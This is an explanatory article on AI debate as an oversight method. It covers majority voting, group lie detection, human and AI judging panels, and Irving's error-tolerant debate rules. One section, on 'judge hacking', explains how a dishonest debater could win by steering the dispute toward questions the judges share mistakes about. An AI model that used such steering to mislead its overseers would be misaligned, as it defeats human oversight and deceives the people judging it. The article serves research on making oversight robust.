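When each judge is right less than 50% of the time, each additional pair of judges makes the majority vote less reliable. An advocate who lowers each judge's accuracy from 54% to 41%, a drop of 13 percentage points, lowers the accuracy of a 101-judge panel's majority vote by 76 points.

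### Mistakes that judges share

An advocate can also defeat a panel without lowering the judges' average accuracy. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time in half of all debates and 28% of the time in the other half, where the dishonest side has found an argument that most people fall for. Their average is still 54%. But a majority of 101 judges will almost always be right in the first half and almost never in the second, so the panel is right about 50% of the time, slightly less often than a single judge.

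Lie detection probably works a little like this, because most judges make the same mistake about a liar who seems honest. The 79% in the table is therefore too high for a panel watching strangers, even though its members are right 54% of the time on average.

The same problem affects how a developer should read the votes. If the judges are independent and equally accurate, only the margin matters:

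odds that the majority is right = (p / (1 − p))ᵐ

where p is each judge's accuracy and m is the winning margin in votes. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right about 94% of the time overall, but after a vote of 8 to 6 the odds are (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1, or about 84%. A narrow vote is a good reason to ask more judges.

A panel can still be reliable when its members disagree. Among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will vote on each side in about 61% of cases, although the majority is almost always right. Unanimity can be more misleading, because a panel whose members all make the same mistake votes the same way as one whose members all know the answer. The formula would give both panels very high odds of being right.

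### Whether groups catch more lies

Groups of people usually detect lies slightly better than individuals, especially when they talk to each other. The best-known evidence comes from Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago, who showed people videos of speakers and asked them to identify the liars, either alone or in groups of three. Medical Xpress' *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015) gives these results:

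| Experiment | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| First | 53.6% | 61.7% |
| Second, with new statements and nearly twice as many people | 53.6% | 60.3% |
| Third, with high-stakes lies | 48.7% | 53.2% |

Groups outperformed individuals in the first experiment almost entirely because they recognised more lies (63.9% compared with 51.2%), according to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*. If half the statements were lies, sensitivity (d′) was about 0.18 for individuals and 0.60 for groups, so the groups were better at telling lies from truths, not just more suspicious. A judge with a d′ of 0.60 would pick the honest speaker from a pair 66% of the time, compared with 55% for a judge with a d′ of 0.18.

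Klein and Epley also combined the verdicts of people in groups of three who had not spoken to each other. These groups were right only 54% of the time in the first experiment, slightly below the 55% that the jury theorem gives for independent judges as accurate as these individuals. Discussion must therefore have added something that counting votes did not. Members may have pointed out things the others had missed, or the group may have worked out whom to trust.

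Other studies have been less consistent. Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues review five of them in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*. In three, groups did better than individuals, though in one of these the advantage was clear only for groups whose members already knew each other. In the fourth, pairs did no better than individuals. In the fifth, which used only two speakers, groups of three to six did no better either.

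Hamlin and colleagues then tested a cheaper method, in which judges read each other's opinions without meeting. They gave 250 people 16 written accounts of holidays, half of them invented. They had selected accounts that about 60% of earlier readers judged correctly. Participants gave a verdict, read the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 other people, and then gave a second verdict. A control group read a short summary of the account instead.

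Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 67.9% among people who saw 13 opinions and from 65.3% to 66.3% among those who saw one. It fell from 61.1% to 58.4% in the control group. People who saw more opinions seemed to improve more, but the differences between those groups were not statistically significant. The difference between the control group and people who saw one opinion was also not significant, though only narrowly (p = 0.051).

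The participants made poor use of the advice. About 70% of the verdicts they saw were correct, so someone who copied one adviser at random would have done at least as well as the people who read 13. If the advisers' errors had been independent, the majority of 13 would have been right about 93% of the time. But participants were no more likely to change their minds when more of the advisers disagreed with them. This is a reason for developers to count the votes themselves instead of relying on a judge to weigh them.

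Groups also seem to help people judge whether news is true, which is closer to a debate judge's task. In *Thinking together*, a single study, people recognised fake news better after a group discussion but not after more thought on their own. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* found that combining separate ratings can work too. It used a small, politically balanced crowd, and political balance is one way to make a crowd's mistakes less alike. The crowd read only the headline and opening of each article but matched fact-checkers who had researched the whole article.

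### Panels that judged AI debates

The most direct evidence on panels of people judging debates comes from Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which found that debate helped people more than it helped weaker AI models. They analysed responses from 507 people, who judged claims about ten scientific and technological topics that few non-experts know well, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules.

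Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement about a topic, such as whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then answered a more specific question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only paid for research into them. The researchers wrote the wrong answer to fit the false general statement. Participants stated their confidence from 0 to 100, then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and answered again. Neither the debaters nor the consultant had hidden text to quote.

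The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants held the false general belief, and many people also began with the wrong specific answer. Starting accuracy near or below 50% therefore results from the design and doesn't show that people are usually worse than chance on such subjects.

| Procedure | Accuracy before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
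| Consultancy, one judge | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Debate, one judge, second question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% | |
| Debate, majority of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Debate, three votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

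Only three gains were statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests: those for single judges of a debate and for each of the two kinds of vote. Consultancy produced no gain.

Debate corrected far more single judges than it misled. About 21% moved from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% moved the other way. In consultancy, 20% moved to the right answer and 23% moved away from it. Among debate judges, accuracy improved most for those who began with the false general belief, from 20% to 44%, but most of them were still wrong.

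The size of the single-judge gain is uncertain. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. It finished nine points ahead, but with groups of 92 and 80 people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### What voting and confidence added

After the experiment, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their answers as votes, so the members of a group never voted together.

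The larger gain from voting is mostly what the jury theorem would lead one to expect. If each judge is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Near p = 0.5, this rises 1.5 times as fast as p does. The individual judges in these groups improved by about 13 points, so

13.0 × 1.5 ≈ 19.5 points

and the majority verdicts improved by 19.4. Voting therefore magnified the effect of the debate. It would have magnified a decline in the same way if the debates had misled people.

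Weighting votes by confidence gives a judge who is 90% confident more influence than one who is 40% confident. This method had the highest accuracy of any, 65.3%, but it was correct for 47 groups and a simple majority was correct for 45, a difference too small to justify choosing one method over the other.

There is better evidence that a judge's confidence is informative after a debate. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges from the debate and discussion experiments, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 and 75% of those at 85 or above. In ordinary lie detection, confidence and accuracy are almost unrelated. Confidence may have been a better guide here because a debate gives the judge arguments to assess.

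A developer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to more judges. That would mean a lot of extra work, since only 28% of verdicts reached a confidence of 85. It would also be risky in consultancy, where the advocate has no opponent. Consultancy raised average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly, whereas debate raised confidence from 58 to 68. Weighting votes by confidence would also reward an advocate for making its supporters very sure of themselves, because one judge at 90 would outvote two at 40.

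Discussion after the debate did not measurably improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Groups of two to four people exchanged messages for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. This seems to conflict with Klein and Epley's results, but the judges of a debate have less to tell each other. Three people watching a video may each notice something different about the speaker, whereas people who have read a debate have all seen the same arguments, already set out by the two sides. The exchanges may also have been too brief to help.

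### Panels of AI judges

AI judges would make large panels much cheaper, but copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven AI judges. In each panel, they prompted some judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and the others to hold a false one, then let the judges discuss the debate.

Panels of seven judges did not have significantly higher final accuracy than panels of three under any method. Making three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to go along with the majority, and in panels made up of copies, those who had the right answer gave in more easily. In panels of seven, outnumbered judges who had the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while outnumbered judges who had the wrong answer switched to the right one 8.6% of the time.

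The results differed when the researchers drew the seven judges from five models and gave them different personal backgrounds. The figures were then 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experiment can't separate the effect of the models from that of the backgrounds. Prompted beliefs may also be a poor substitute for real ones, since the researchers instructed judges both to answer from their assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough.

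The human judges rarely changed their minds during discussion, and did so about equally often in each direction, so they did not show the same weakness. This is somewhat reassuring about people, but Carro and colleagues did not compare diverse human panels with uniform ones.

### Judge hacking

In all these experiments, the researchers chose which claim each debater defended. A debater that could choose its own claims would have another way to win. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, is about debates that break a claim into smaller and smaller ones, as prover-estimator debate does. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, it shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and calls urgently for solutions.

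Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, explains the problem as one of steering the dispute toward a question the judge gets wrong. Many people believe, for example, that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after five heads in a row. A judge with this belief may be right about nearly everything else, but that accuracy doesn't help if a dishonest debater can make the dispute depend on a question about runs of luck.

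A simple calculation shows why even a small error rate is dangerous. Suppose that a judge is wrong about 5% of small claims, always the same ones, and that a debater knows which ones and can steer the debate to any of 20 unrelated claims. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of them is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Voudouris's partial remedy is "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge each debate. Suppose that there are three jurors with unrelated blind spots of the same size. The debater now needs a claim that at least two of them misjudge. The chance that a given claim qualifies is

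3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.0073

and the chance of finding one among 20 is

1 − 0.9927²⁰ ≈ 0.14

But if the jurors all have the same blind spots, the chance is still 64%. Voudouris also warns that a jury can amplify a shared bias. If a bias misleads 59% of people on some question, a panel of 101 will get that question wrong about 97% of the time, by the same arithmetic as the table above.

A developer therefore gains more by choosing jurors who make different mistakes than by adding jurors who make the same ones. Experts from different fields may have different blind spots, but some reasoning errors are so common that no jury will be free of them. An opponent may protect better against those, because it can explain an error, such as the one about coin tosses, to the jurors before they vote. We can't tell from Carro and colleagues' results how well either protection works against steering,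 since their debaters had fixed claims and had not trained against a jury.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes changing the rules of the debate instead of the jury. He assumes that people answer at most a small share of questions wrongly, written ε, but that nobody knows which ones. An honest argument should then be strong enough to survive errors in any share of that size. The proposal works like this:

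1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks some human answers as mistaken.
3. The rule may mark at most a share ε of all questions.
4. If the debate reaches a question that the rule marks, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions, all equally likely, and ε is 1%. Bob can then overturn ten answers. If Alice's case depends on one human answer, he overturns it and she loses. If she needs most of 99 answers to support her and 66 do, at least 56 still will after Bob has overturned ten, and she wins. Irving argues that, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives an ε share of errors.

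Bob could not write out a rule that covers every possible question, so Irving reuses the saved copies from cross-examination. A copy of Bob from before the debate decides which human answers to reject, and testing it on a random sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many. But the copy would need to have worked out much of Bob's strategy in advance, which could be very hard.

The proposal also depends on which questions count towards the share. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer debates towards questions that nobody normally asks, and people could be wrong about most of those. Developers can observe which questions debates reach, so they could measure the share among those instead. They would still have to assume that people answer enough of them correctly.

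The computer engineer Wei Dai raised two objections in a comment on Irving's proposal. One is that Bob could potentially overturn every answer that matters. If there are a million possible questions instead of 1,000, an ε of 1% lets him overturn 10,000 answers, enough to include all 99 in Alice's case. She would then lose even though her argument was sound. Wei Dai's example was a debate about whether a computer program ever stops running, where the relevant answers are a tiny fraction of all the answers about programs.

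The other objection is that nobody can measure ε for the questions where oversight matters most. Researchers need the right answers to find out how often people are wrong, but people need help from debate because they don't have those answers.

Irving replied with two ways to choose the number. In one, developers could have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of the questions, and use their answers to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. This could work for errors caused by haste or ignorance, but it would miss errors the experts share. It also requires developers to know which questions to sample.

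Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. Irving concedes that this "isn't amazing", because it sets ε by what the system can tolerate rather than by what is safe. If people are wrong about 3% of the questions but the system stops making progress above 2%, developers would set ε just below 2%. The protocol would no longer guarantee a safe answer, and developers would have no measurement that revealed the problem.
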